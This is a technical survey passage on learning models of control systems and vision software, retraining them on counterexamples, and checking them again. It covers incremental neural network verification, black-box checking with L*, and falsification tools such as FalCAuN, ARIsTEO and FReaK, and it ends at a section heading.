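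The network started with 1,500 training images. On ordinary test images, its precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and its recall (the share of cars it found) were both about 98%. A search still found thousands of counterexamples, defined as images on which precision or recall fell below 75%. For each search method, the researchers added 750 counterexamples to the training images, retrained the network, and tested it on held-out counterexamples. The table gives the average gain over five such test sets.

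| Images added | Precision gain (points) | Recall gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cropped, flipped or blurred copies | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Counterexamples from random sampling | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Random, with a minimum distance between them | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| Evenly spread over all settings | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| Focused on where earlier ones were found | 16.1 | 6.2 |

(The recall gain for evenly spread samples follows from the accuracies in the paper's table. The paper's text gives 14.57, which doesn't match them.)

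The focused method improved recall by 21 points on its own kind of counterexample, but by only 2 to 4 points on the other test sets. Evenly spread samples worked well on every test set, but each took 92 seconds to find, compared with 30 seconds for random sampling. All the gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose test images that the original network had failed on, and almost any retraining would fix a few of those. A fairer baseline than zero is therefore the 5-point gain from ordinary copies.

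An error table can focus data collection with less effort. Dreossi and colleagues used one to list the features of each counterexample, such as the car model, background and brightness. Restricting the search to the most common features produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 from random sampling. Adding 250 of these images to the training set worked about as well as adding 750 random ones. Engineers could keep a similar table for refuted replays, with columns for speed, load and battery charge.

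### Training from scratch or from the old weights

Engineers can retrain the network from scratch, fitting the old and new data together from random weights, or fine-tune it by continuing from the old weights, usually for a shorter time. Kötz and colleagues' tool retrains from scratch, while the humanoid robot study fine-tunes its much larger world model. Retraining from scratch seems the safer default for a small network that trains in minutes, because the result doesn't depend on the order the data arrived in. Fine-tuning takes less compute and keeps the network closer to the old one, which helps when reusing earlier proofs.

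One new recording is small compared with the old data. If there are 100,000 old steps and 50 new ones, all weighted equally, the new steps make up 0.05% of the training data and may have almost no effect on the network. Counting each new step 100 times raises their share to 4.8%. A very high weight makes the network fit the measurement noise of one run, so it is better to repeat the run a few times than to keep raising the weight.

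Every refuted replay is by definition a safe run, so the data from these replays is biased. If engineers retrain only on this data, the network may learn to predict safety too often, including where its predicted failures were correct. They should also include recordings of confirmed failures and check that the retrained network still predicts those failures.

### Errors that come back

A network uses the same weights for all its predictions, so training it on one region can make its predictions worse in another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of remedy: training on old samples again, penalising changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, and adding new capacity for new tasks.

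In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) trained a network to 98.8% accuracy on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then enlarged it and trained it only on 5 to 9. Its accuracy on all ten digits was 46.9%, about what a network would score if it recognised only the new digits. When they mixed 20% of the old images into the new training data, accuracy reached 93.0%.

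For learned models of dynamics, the evidence is more mixed. *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a world model forgets what it learned earlier when the old data is no longer available. Its method, DRAGO, generates artificial transitions that resemble the lost ones and adds them to the training data. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) finds that the forgetting happens in the actor, the part that chooses actions. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when large pretrained robot controllers learn one task after another. It attributes this partly to the controllers' size and partly to training on data from their own behaviour, and forgetting returned when the researchers removed any part of the recipe. A model that predicts the next state may behave differently from these controllers.

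Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, avoid forgetting by using a shallow model that is always the best fit to all the data so far. They prove that its total error exceeds the best fixed model's by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of steps. Their agent outperformed agents that combined deep world models with various remedies for forgetting. But the guarantee only compares the shallow model with others of the same kind, so it doesn't help if none of them can describe the system well.

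In most of these experiments, old data is scarce or missing. The loop's engineers still have their recordings, so they can train on everything and avoid the worst losses, though smaller ones are still possible. Dreossi and colleagues ran three rounds of searching and retraining, and kept all the earlier counterexamples in the training set. Their best network from the second round had a precision of 86% on held-out counterexamples from the first. In the third round, they trained four networks with different proportions of new images, which scored between 71% and 84%. All four scored at least 98% on the original test images, so that test would not have revealed the loss.

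This is a good reason to hold back some recordings from every round and test each new network on them separately. A useful test set includes ordinary runs, earlier refuted counterexamples with some runs near them, and confirmed failures. The proportion of new data also needs testing in each round. Adding 17% worked best for Dreossi and colleagues in the first and third rounds, and 50% in the second.

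### Refitting a model of a car's vision

In their study of vision errors, Ghosh and colleagues refit a model in a quite different way. They leave the vision software unchanged and learn a simple surrogate that describes how wrong it can be. A driving simulator that includes this software serves as the real system. The surrogate has only a few state variables, such as speed and distance to an obstacle, and gives a range of values that the vision software might report in each state.

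The method has three components, which take turns:

1. A control synthesizer looks for controller settings that keep the surrogate safe.
2. A verifier tries this controller in the simulator and searches for unsafe runs.
3. A surrogate model generator uses those runs to correct the surrogate's ranges.

Here the surrogate makes the opposite error from the one in a refuted replay. It predicts that the controller is safe, but the car then crashes in the simulator, so each counterexample is a failure the surrogate missed. The method can find these failures because it searches the simulator directly. The same search with a physical car would be slow and dangerous.

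The first surrogate assumes perfect vision. Every unsafe run then provides pairs of true states and the values the vision software reported for them. The generator groups these pairs into clusters and draws the smallest box that contains the states in each cluster. Within each box, it uses linear programming (a standard method for optimising under linear constraints) to fit one straight-line function below all the reported values and another above them. The surrogate allows any value between the two functions. Outside the boxes, it still assumes perfect vision, which is optimistic because the verifier may not have found a failure there yet.

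The cycle ends in success when the verifier finds no unsafe run within a fixed number of tries. It ends in failure if no controller settings keep the surrogate safe, or if refitting leaves the surrogate unchanged, because the next round would then repeat the last one.

In the first case study, a car had to stay within 1 m of the centre of its lane and settle close to the centre within 4 seconds. The controller steers by adding two weighted terms, one for the car's heading and one for its estimated distance from the centre. The weights started at −0.5 and −0.8. After a couple of rounds and 11 counterexamples, they were −3.93 and −0.63, and the verifier found no more failures. The new controller relies mostly on the heading, because the compass is accurate and the camera's estimate of the distance is not. The counterexamples were rare cases that did not appear in randomly generated data.

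In the second, a car had to brake for traffic cones without being hit from behind. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones from a camera image, and the first controller acted on any estimate below 25 m. In the counterexamples, the cones were much further away than the network estimated, and the car braked so early that the car behind ran into it. After refitting, only a few counterexamples remained, all with a broken-down car near the cones that was nearly the same colour as them. After another refit, the controller used only estimates below 16.5 m, and the verifier found no more failures. The final surrogate used 40 counterexamples.

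The state of Ghosh and colleagues' surrogate didn't include colour, so the same true distance could lead to different estimates. No single prediction could have been right for all of them, but the surrogate predicts a range, which the refit could widen to cover them. But the wider range led to a more cautious controller, which ignores estimates above 16.5 m even when the colours are easy to tell apart. Ghosh and colleagues note that a designer should add colour to the state if the vision software is sensitive to it.

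### When more data cannot help

A network that predicts a single value has more trouble with a missing variable. Suppose half the braking tests take place on a wet road, where the vehicle brakes from 25 m/s at only 5 m/s², and nobody records whether the road is wet. If the network minimises its squared error, it will learn the average of 5 and 8, which is 6.5 m/s². It then predicts a stop after 48.1 m, just before the wall. The vehicle actually stops after 39.1 m on a dry road and hits the wall on a wet one. More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of the average more precise, so the network still fails to predict the collisions on the wet road, which are half the outcomes.

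The model may instead be too simple to represent how the vehicle brakes. Suppose the road is dry again, but the brakes fade at high speed, so the real deceleration is 8 m/s² from 10, 15 and 20 m/s and 6 m/s² from 25 m/s. A model limited to a straight line, fitted to these four points, predicts 8.4, 7.8, 7.2 and 6.6 m/s². It therefore predicts a safe stop from 25 m/s after 47.3 m, while the vehicle needs 52.1 m. A thousand more tests at each speed would give the same line. If engineers give the tests at 25 m/s more weight, the line fits better there and worse at lower speeds. The worse fit at lower speeds can look like forgetting, but mixing in old data won't fix it.

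To tell these cases apart, engineers can repeat some runs from the same state with the same inputs and compare the spread of the outcomes with the network's error. Statisticians call this a lack-of-fit test.

| What the engineers observe | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs agree, and the network fits its training runs but not new runs nearby | Too little data | Collect more |
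| Repeated runs agree, but the network is still wrong on its own training runs | The model is too simple, or training stopped too early | Train longer, then try a larger network |
| Repeated runs differ by more than the measurement error | A missing variable, or real randomness | Measure the variable, or predict a range |

If repeated stops from 25 m/s give decelerations near 8 or 5 m/s² and none in between, a missing variable is more likely than random variation. A sensor that detects a wet road would solve the problem. Where that isn't possible, the network can take the last few measurements as an additional input, since the first half-second of braking shows how well the tyres grip. If neither helps, the network can predict a range or a probability, as Ghosh and colleagues' surrogate does in a simple form.

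These comparisons need repeated runs. With one run per state, a missing variable is hard to distinguish from a model that is too simple, because both leave an error after refitting.

### What happens to earlier proofs

All the proofs made before retraining were about the old weights. Pham and Sun measured how many of the proven properties an automatic verifier could still prove for the new network. Their test cases included 42 small networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, each with one proven safety property. For two image classifiers, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR10), the proven properties were that tiny changes to certain images would not change the answer. For a network that predicts income from census data, they were that changing a person's gender would not change the prediction.

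| Networks | Proofs before | New data only | With 20% old data | With samples from the proofs' regions | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 42 | 37 | 42 | 41 | 42 |
| MNIST | 25 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| CIFAR10 | 25 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| Census | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A property may still be true after its proof is lost, because this verifier sometimes fails to prove true properties. Even so, none of the 50 proofs about images held after ordinary retraining. The income network kept all its proofs, and Pham and Sun suspect this is because its new data resembled the old.

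The samples from the proofs' regions are inputs that an earlier proof covers, labelled with the old network's output. There are only 5 for each ACAS Xu network and 10 per proof for the other networks. For CIFAR10, they preserved more proofs than a fifth of the original data did, because the original data rarely falls in the small regions that the proofs cover. The full method also penalises changes that would break a proof and, if one still breaks, adjusts the weights to restore it.

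In the replay loop, this technique needs care because the old network's output is a good label only where that network was right. If a refuted counterexample lies in a region that an old proof covers, preserving the proof may also preserve the error. Pham and Sun acknowledge that new data can contradict old properties, and recommend training a new network from scratch if accuracy drops too far or the proofs can't be repaired.

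Before retraining, *SafeAdapt* (2026) computes a region of controller weights within which every network keeps a safety guarantee, then confines training to that region. If the same method were applied to a world model, the correction needed after a refuted replay might lie outside the region.

### Checking the new network faster

Even when a proof has to be redone, the old one can speed up the new one. Many exact verifiers first compute rough bounds on a network's output. If these are too loose to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the problem in two, for example by whether a neuron is on or off, and tries again on each half. The splits form a tree. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) save this tree, remove the splits that helped little, and use the rest as the starting point for checking the changed network. Their tool,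 IVAN, still recomputes the bounds for the new weights, so its proofs are as sound as those built from scratch.

IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu. In the best case, it cut a tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speed-up. These tests changed the networks only by rounding their weights to fewer bits, which is a milder change than retraining on new data. With random changes of up to 2% to every weight, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast. At 10%, it was slower than verifying from scratch for four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited them.

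*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reuses the tree but starts with the parts most likely to contain a counterexample. Its tool, Olive, was on average about 1.7 to 36 times as fast as starting again, depending on the network, compared with 1.6 to 3.6 times for IVAN on the same problems. Most of the advantage came from cases where a counterexample existed. When the property was true, Olive was about as fast as IVAN, since both had to check every part. Olive should therefore help the replay loop most while the network still predicts failures, and less in the last round, when the aim is to prove that none remain.

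Neither team tested networks retrained on counterexamples. Ugare and colleagues say that typical fine-tuning changes a network less overall than their 2% test did, so some speed-up seems likely after light fine-tuning. Retraining from scratch may give the neurons entirely different roles, so there is little reason to expect the old splits to help. A larger network also has neurons that the old tree doesn't contain.

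A verifier can also share work between the many checks that one network needs, such as one for each cell of an abstraction. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that records combinations of splits already ruled out and skips them in related checks. Other methods store a range of values at a layer inside the network, once that range is known to lead to a safe output. If a later check's values at that layer fall within the range, the verifier can stop there. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit varies widely and that sharing can even slow verification down. If a network has seven layers that take equally long to check, the stored range sits after the third, and half the checks fall within it, sharing saves at most half of four-sevenths of the work. That is a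 speed-up of 1.4, before counting the time spent creating and searching the stored ranges. The paper's own tool, which decides where to store ranges and whether to use them at all, was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier method.

Sometimes a bound on the difference between the two networks is enough. Ugare and colleagues point to ReluDiff, a method that can compute such bounds. In the braking example, the old network predicted 8 m/s² at all speeds up to 20 m/s, and a vehicle at 20 m/s needs a little more than 4 m/s² to stop before the wall. If the new network's predictions at these speeds are within 0.5 m/s² of the old ones, it predicts at least 7.5 m/s² and a stop within 26.7 m, so the slower cell is still safe. For a network that predicts one step at a time, the differences can build up, so this shortcut works only over short runs or with a large margin.

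The division into cells is also worth keeping as a starting point, because a split at 20 m/s will probably still be useful. But the steps between cells must be recomputed from the new network, and any that the old abstraction ruled out may now be possible. The recordings remain valid until someone changes the machine, because they describe the real system.

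## How does the loop work when the learned model is a finite automaton?

In the earliest complete version of the loop, the learned model is a finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the response and next state for each state and input. This version avoids two problems that arise with a neural network, where retraining can bring old errors back and nothing in the loop limits the number of rounds. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) designed it in *Black Box Checking*, partly for customers who have to test a system before accepting it but can't see its design.

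A model checker can work on a finite automaton directly, so this loop needs no abstraction. Every counterexample is already a run of the learned model and can go straight to replay.

### The steps

The method assumes that the real system is deterministic and has finitely many states, and that the tester can always reset it to the same starting state. The tester also has to know all the possible inputs, see the response to each one, and have an upper bound on the number of states. The loop then has four steps:

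1. Run chosen sequences of inputs on the real system, each from a reset, and build an automaton that reproduces the responses. This automaton is the current hypothesis.
2. Check the hypothesis against the specification.
3. If there is a counterexample, reset the real system and give it the same inputs. If it fails as predicted, report a bug. If it responds differently, use the mismatch to improve the hypothesis and go back to step 2.
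4. If there is no counterexample, run a conformance test, which compares the hypothesis with the real system on many input sequences, whatever the specification requires. If the two ever differ, improve the hypothesis and go back to step 2. If they never do, declare that the system satisfies the specification.

The conformance test looks for any difference between the model and the system, so it can also find failures that the model misses. The basic loop for neural networks has no step for finding these.

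Replay is much simpler here than on a test track. Every counterexample starts from the reset state, which is always reachable, and the system is deterministic, so one run is enough to tell whether the counterexample is real. The exception is a specification about endless behaviour, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", because its counterexample is a loop that repeats forever and can't be replayed in full. Peled and colleagues therefore repeat the loop n + 1 times, where n is the upper bound on the number of states. With at most n states, the system must start two of these repetitions in the same state, so it could repeat the loop forever.

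### A ticket gate with a hidden limit

Suppose a ticket gate opens when someone pushes it if it has at least one credit. Each coin adds one credit, up to a limit of two, and the gate keeps any further coins without adding credit. The gate therefore has three states, for zero, one and two credits. The testers can insert coins, push the gate and reset it, but they don't know about the limit.

A coin is unused until it has let someone through. The specification is that a push always opens the gate when there is at least one unused coin, as long as the number of unused coins never exceeds three.

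The learning algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It fills in a table where each row is a sequence of inputs from a reset, and each column is a test to run afterwards. Rows with the same results count as the same state until some test gives different results for them. For the gate, the first test is a single push. (The full algorithm also has a column for inserting a coin, but the gate accepts every coin, so that column is the same in every row.)

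| Inputs so far | First push | Second push |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| Push | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| Coin | Opens | Stays locked |
| Coin, push | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| Coin, coin | Opens | Opens |
| Coin, coin, push | Opens | Stays locked |
| Coin, coin, coin | Opens | Opens |

In the first round, L* fills in only the "First push" column for rows with at most two inputs. It finds two different results, so the first hypothesis has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks the gate, another coin changes nothing, and a push that opens the gate locks it again.

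The model checker finds that this hypothesis breaks the specification because the hypothesis predicts that the gate is locked after two coins and one push, although one coin is still unused. The counterexample is coin, coin, push, push, with the gate staying locked at the second push.

The testers replay the counterexample, and the real gate opens both times, which refutes it. L* adds the sequence and its prefixes as rows and finds that "coin" and "coin, coin" lead to different states, because a push has different consequences after each. It adds the "Second push" column to distinguish them. The new hypothesis has three states.

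In this hypothesis, a third coin leaves the gate in the same state as two coins. The model checker now returns a counterexample of three coins followed by three pushes, in which the gate stays locked at the third push. The real gate also stays locked when the testers replay the sequence, which confirms the counterexample, so they report that the gate does not count the third coin.

The conformance test played no part in finding this bug, but it would have been necessary if the specification had required only that nobody gets through without paying. The two-state hypothesis satisfies that requirement, so there would have been no counterexample to replay, even though the hypothesis is wrong about the gate.

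### Why the loop ends

Two rows with different results must lead to different states of the real system, because a deterministic system always responds to the same test in the same way from the same state. The hypothesis therefore never has more states than the system's minimal automaton, the smallest automaton that behaves exactly like the system.

Each mismatch, whether from a replay or a conformance test, also adds at least one state to the hypothesis. If the system's minimal automaton has l states, the hypothesis behaves exactly like the system after at most l − 1 mismatches. The gate has three states and its first hypothesis had two, so only one mismatch was possible.

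Later tests can split the automaton's states but never merge them, so it can't lose a distinction the way a retrained neural network can. A neural network also has no count of states that grows towards a known limit, so this argument doesn't show that retraining one will ever converge.

The argument depends on reliable resets and repeatable responses. If a worn sensor made the gate miss an occasional push, the same sequence could give different results on different days. L* could then keep adding states to account for the noise, with no limit on the hypothesis's size.

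### What a clean result rests on

Showing that the real system has no violations takes much more evidence than confirming a counterexample, because an automaton learned from a few experiments, unlike an abstraction, may leave out some of the system's behavior. Groce, Peled and Yannakakis point out in the 2006 version of *Adaptive Model Checking* that verification can therefore succeed only once the learned model is equivalent to the real system.

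The conformance test has to establish this equivalence. Peled and colleagues use a test by Vasilevskii and Chow, which takes the real system to each state of the hypothesis in turn. From each one, it tries every sequence of inputs up to a certain length, then runs the tests that tell states apart. If the hypothesis has l states and the real system has at most n, the sequences need to be n − l + 1 inputs long. With k possible inputs, the cost grows in proportion to

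l² × n × kⁿ⁻ˡ⁺¹.

The exponent depends on the gap between the bound n and the number of states in the hypothesis. With ten possible inputs and no gap, there are 10 one-input sequences to try from each state. With a gap of five states, the sequences are six inputs long, and there are a million to try from each state. Peled and colleagues start by assuming no gap and raise the assumed size one state at a time until it reaches n, so they first find the mismatches that short tests can reveal.

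No strategy can avoid this growth in the worst case. A keypad lock with ten digits and a secret six-digit code, where any wrong digit sends the lock back to the beginning, has only seven states. But a tester who has tried fewer than a million codes can't rule out that an untried code opens it. Peled and colleagues use this kind of automaton, which they consider pathological, to prove that the worst-case cost grows exponentially with n. For almost all randomly constructed automata, the time needed to find an existing error grows only polynomially with the number of states, though proving that there is no error still requires the full conformance test.

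The bound n has to come from knowledge of the design or from an estimate. Experiments can't establish it, because any finite set of them also fits some larger automaton that behaves differently later on. If the estimate is too low, the loop can accept a faulty system as correct, and if it is too high, the test may take too long to be practical.

Without a bound, testers can still run the loop for as long as they have time, and any failure they confirm is real. For specifications about finite behaviour, if the search finds nothing, either the system is correct or both its size and its shortest counterexample exceed some limit that depends on how long the testers searched.

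### Starting from an outdated model

Black-box checking starts with no model, which wastes work if the testers already have one for an earlier version of the system. In the original 2002 version of their paper, Groce and colleagues reuse the old model, a method they call adaptive model checking.

The old model provides the initial rows and columns for L*. The rows are input sequences that reached each of its states, and the columns are tests that distinguished those states. L* fills in every result by running the current system, so an outdated model can lead to unnecessary experiments but not to false results in the table. Groce and colleagues prove that if the old model is still correct, its rows alone or its columns alone are enough for L* to recover it without a conformance test.

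The experiments tested the method on two versions of a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent between memories, using a formal model of the protocol as the real system. They included deliberate differences between this system and the old model, and used specifications chosen because the system breaks them. The table compares learning from scratch with starting from both the old rows and the old columns.

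| States in the system | Specification | Time from scratch (s) | Time with old model (s) | Counterexample length from scratch | Counterexample length with old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 529 | First | 1,234 | 195 | 90 | 211 |
| 529 | Second | 934 | 198 | 113 | 539 |
| 136 | First | 913 | 7 | 25 | 114 |
| 136 | Second | 13,917 | 7 | 118 | 142 |

Starting from the old model made the search about 5 to 2,000 times as fast. The paper's text gives a slowdown of 2.2 to 100 times for starting from scratch, which doesn't match its tables. But starting from scratch gave shorter counterexamples, which are easier for an engineer to understand. In the larger system, it found the second failure with a hypothesis of 174 states, while the adaptive method had learned 489 states before finding it. Learning from scratch may therefore be better when a short counterexample is likely.

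How much the old model helps depends on what has changed. In the 2006 version, Groce and colleagues explain that L* quickly learns when a step between states has disappeared. New features are harder, because the old tests may not tell the new states apart. In one bad case, users must now enter a security code before anything else works. Every old route to a state then fails at the first input, even though the rest of the system is the same. The old tests are still useful once L* has found the code.

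### How quickly it finds bugs

Peled and colleagues check every hypothesis, but most later users of the method check only the final learned model. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this delays finding bugs. The study used 77 automata that represent real software, some describing implementations of Bluetooth and of the security protocols SSH and DTLS, and others describing controllers from the company ASML. The automata contain 310 violations of their specifications.

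The researchers compared the two approaches on 118 of these violations, in 32 systems small enough to learn completely. They counted queries, each one a sequence of inputs run on the system. On average, black-box checking found a violation with 3% of the queries required to learn the full model, and it never needed more than 53%.

This works because a hypothesis can be badly incomplete and still predict a real failure. Across the benchmarks, the hypotheses had an average of 17 states when they led to a bug, while the systems averaged 210. The largest system had 3,966 states, and hypotheses with about 14 states revealed violations of 5 of its 17 specifications.

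Some bugs appeared without any prediction from the learned model. Pellen and colleagues added a monitor that checks every response against the specification, including those during learning and conformance testing. With the monitor, finding a bug took on average 79% as many queries as without it. A loop with a neural network could likewise check every recording it collects for training against the specification.

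Thirty of the systems come from the industrial track of RERS 2019, a competition for verification tools. Some of these are too large to learn completely, but Pellen and colleagues report that black-box checking still found 96% of the violations. They describe this as an average over 50 runs with different random choices, but their totals suggest that a single run finds fewer. On average, a run found 278 of the 310 violations across all the systems. All the misses were in the RERS systems, so a run found about 150 of the 182 violations there, or 82%. The 50 runs together found 176 of the 182, about 97%, so the reported 96% seems closer to the combined result.

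Pellen and colleagues also tested directly from the specifications, without learning a model. For 48 violations, they allowed ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries. Direct testing found 32 of the violations and black-box checking found all 48, although they had chosen violations that it finds with fairly little effort.

Black-box checking saves few queries when the system satisfies the specification, because there is no counterexample to find. In the 43 fully learned systems that satisfied at least one specification, it took on average 92% of the queries that ordinary learning took to finish. This figure leaves out the final conformance test, because the researchers had the true automata and could stop as soon as a hypothesis matched. A tester with an unknown system can't tell when the hypothesis matches and has to keep testing.

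All the systems in the study were simulations that ran the known automata. Learning one real SSH implementation had taken two days, about half of it spent on conformance testing the final hypothesis, while learning the simulated version took about 40 seconds. Pellen and colleagues estimate that their experiments, which ran for six days, would have taken decades on real implementations. They tested only safety properties, which a finite run can violate, and used one learning algorithm and one conformance tester. The RERS specifications were generated automatically, so violations of them may differ from the mistakes engineers make.

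### Applying it to continuous signals

A car's speed can take infinitely many values, so L* can't learn an automaton from it directly. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) presents FalCAuN, a tool that first reduces the signals to a few symbols. The real system here is a simulator of a car's automatic transmission. At each step, the throttle is either 0 or 100 and the brake either 0 or 325, which gives four possible inputs. For the outputs, the tool records only which of the specification's inequalities hold. If the specification is that the speed must stay below 100, speeds of 20 and 90 get the same symbol.

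FalCAuN then learns an automaton over these symbols, checks it and replays any counterexample on the simulator. If the automaton passes, the tool searches for a mismatch between the automaton and the simulator instead of running the full Vasilevskii–Chow test. Any simulator failure that the automaton doesn't predict is a mismatch, so the tool looks for such failures by searching for inputs that lower the simulator's robustness value. FalCAuN can also check several specifications on the same automaton, which saves simulator runs.

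In Waga's experiments, FalCAuN with a genetic algorithm found violations of more specifications on average than Breach, a leading falsification tool that searches the simulator directly. Breach could set the pedals to any value in their range, while FalCAuN could only release them or press them fully, so it would miss a failure that happens only at half throttle. The four combinations of pedal settings still allow about 10¹⁸ input sequences over 30 steps.

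The termination argument doesn't apply to these systems. Speeds of 60.1 and 60.2 may give the same symbol now but lead to different ones 20 steps later, so L* may keep finding new states, with no realistic upper bound on their number. Waga notes that the assumption behind the proof fails for most systems of this kind and uses the method only for testing. FalCAuN currently supports systems implemented in Java and Simulink, so applying it to a physical car would require extra software to send the inputs and record the responses, and a way to reset the car before every run.

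## How well does the loop find failures in continuous control systems?

FalCAuN can learn an automaton of a car's transmission because it first reduces the signals to a few symbols. Four other tools (ARIsTEO, FReaK, NNFal and FalConN) keep the signals as numbers, such as the engine speed at each moment, and fit a model that predicts them. In the published tests of all four, a simulator serves as the real system. The tools search for failures but don't try to prove that there are none, so the important measures are how often they find one and how many simulator runs they need.

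The alternative to a learned model is direct search, which runs the simulator on every candidate input and uses the robustness value to choose the next one. A learned model reduces the number of simulator runs if it is accurate enough to identify inputs that cause failures.

### ARIsTEO: an equation fitted to one run

ARIsTEO is the oldest of the four. Menghi and colleagues built it for slow simulators, such as their satellite model that takes 84 minutes per run. Its surrogate comes from system identification, in which an engineer chooses the form of an equation and a program finds the coefficients that best fit the recorded inputs and outputs. In one of the simplest forms, the next output y is a weighted sum of recent outputs and recent inputs u:

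y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + b₁u(t−1) + b₂u(t−2) + error.

A single simulator run is enough for ARIsTEO to fit its first surrogate. For the satellite, this run covers 24 hours at about 32 samples per second, or 2.77 million time points. The inputs are the temperatures at four components, and the output is the satellite's orientation. In each round, ARIsTEO tries up to 100 inputs on the surrogate (1,000 for some systems). If the simulator doesn't reproduce a failure found on the surrogate, ARIsTEO refits the same form of equation to the old and new runs together.

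Menghi and colleagues compared 35 versions of the surrogate, including nonlinear ones that can contain neural networks, and ranked them by how often and how quickly the loop found failures. The two best were linear. Ranking them this way, rather than by how accurately they predicted the system, is sensible because a surrogate with large errors is still useful if it leads the search to an input that makes the real system fail.

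They then compared ARIsTEO with S-Taliro, a well-known direct search tool. Repeating all the experiments often enough on the satellite would have taken about 50 years of computing, so they used five small models that run quickly. The time a surrogate saves can't be seen on a fast model, so the researchers used timings from the satellite to work out how many rounds each tool could complete in the same time on a slow simulator. For example, they gave ARIsTEO 11 rounds and S-Taliro 14.

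The table shows how often each tool found a failure, averaged over six such budgets with 100 repetitions each.

| Model | ARIsTEO | S-Taliro |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 94.8% | 7.7% |
| Fuel control | 100% | 85.2% |
| Health care | 31.3% | 12.2% |
| Smart home, first version | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| Smart home, second version | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Average | 47.8% | 23.8% |

ARIsTEO found violations about twice as often as the baseline. The paper summarizes this as 23.9% more violations, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. Nearly three quarters of the difference comes from the transmission model, and the surrogate made almost no difference on the two smart-home models. Menghi and colleagues suggest that the smart-home models are harder to approximate because they have more outputs and shorter runs.

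There are two reasons to treat the averages with some caution. First, the researchers chose the best surrogate using the same five models they used for the comparison, which favours ARIsTEO. Second, on the health care model, ARIsTEO succeeded in 40% of repetitions with 13 rounds but only 13% with 15 rounds. More rounds should not make the tool worse, and the drop is too large to be chance, so there may be an error in the experiment or the table.

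On a slow simulator, the estimated average time was 19 hours for ARIsTEO and 25 hours for S-Taliro. Menghi and colleagues report a saving of 31.3%, but these averages give 24%. The reported figure may be an average of the percentage savings in each case.

On the satellite simulator, they tested the 2-degree pointing requirement and two variants for more serious violations, each with a wide and a narrow range of temperatures. ARIsTEO found a violation in all six combinations, in about four hours each. S-Taliro found none for the two more serious requirements in the same time, but four hours allows only about two runs of the simulator, too few for any direct search to do much. ARIsTEO succeeded in its first round every time, before refitting its surrogate, so the satellite results are good evidence for searching a surrogate but don't show whether retraining it helps.

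### FReaK: solving for the worst trajectory

ARIsTEO samples inputs on its surrogate, so it can miss a failure that the surrogate predicts. *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) introduces FReaK, a tool whose surrogate is simple enough for a program to calculate the worst case instead of sampling.

The surrogate is a Koopman model, which describes a nonlinear system with linear equations by adding extra quantities to the state. Suppose a system has two variables that change at each step as follows:

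x′ = 0.9x and y′ = 0.5y + x².

The x² term makes the system nonlinear. But if we define z = x², then z′ = 0.81z and y′ = 0.5y + z, and all three equations are linear. In practice, a program chooses many such quantities and fits the coefficients to recorded runs.

This example is unusually convenient because a finite list of extra quantities makes its equations exactly linear. Kötz and colleagues point out that many nonlinear systems have no such list, and that linear approximations work poorly for systems that can settle in more than one place. A Koopman model will therefore usually have errors.

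A linear model makes the search much easier. FReaK computes the model's reachable set, which contains every state the model can reach from the allowed starting states with the allowed inputs. It then searches this set for the trajectory with the lowest robustness value by solving a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

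The whole numbers represent choices. Suppose the specification is that in every 30-second window, the gap between two cars must reach 15 m at least once. The robustness value depends on the largest gap in each window, and the program uses variables that can only be 0 or 1 to select the moment when it occurs. Thirty of these variables have about a billion combinations. Solvers can skip most of them, but the time can still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

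If the simulator doesn't fail on the resulting trajectory, FReaK retrains the Koopman model and solves the problem again.

The basic loop stops when the learned model satisfies the specification. FReaK can continue even if the model predicts no failure, because it can still replay the model's least robust trajectory. This tests the real system under the conditions the model predicts are closest to failure, and it can uncover a failure the model did not predict.

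Bak and colleagues tested FReaK on all 19 benchmarks from the 2022 edition of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification and falsification tools. On 16 of them, FReaK needed fewer simulator runs on average than any tool that had taken part. It also reliably found failures on three benchmarks where no other tool could do so consistently.

The same group addresses the slow optimisation in a follow-up, *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025). They replace the 0-or-1 variables with a weighted version of the robustness value, so the problem no longer needs whole numbers. They also add weights when fitting the Koopman model to compensate for its errors. They report that the weights made the calculation considerably faster and reduced the number of simulator runs. The reduction in runs is the more interesting gain, because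 it suggests that some of the earlier runs were used to correct errors that a better fit could have avoided.

### NNFal: a network that doesn't learn from its mistakes

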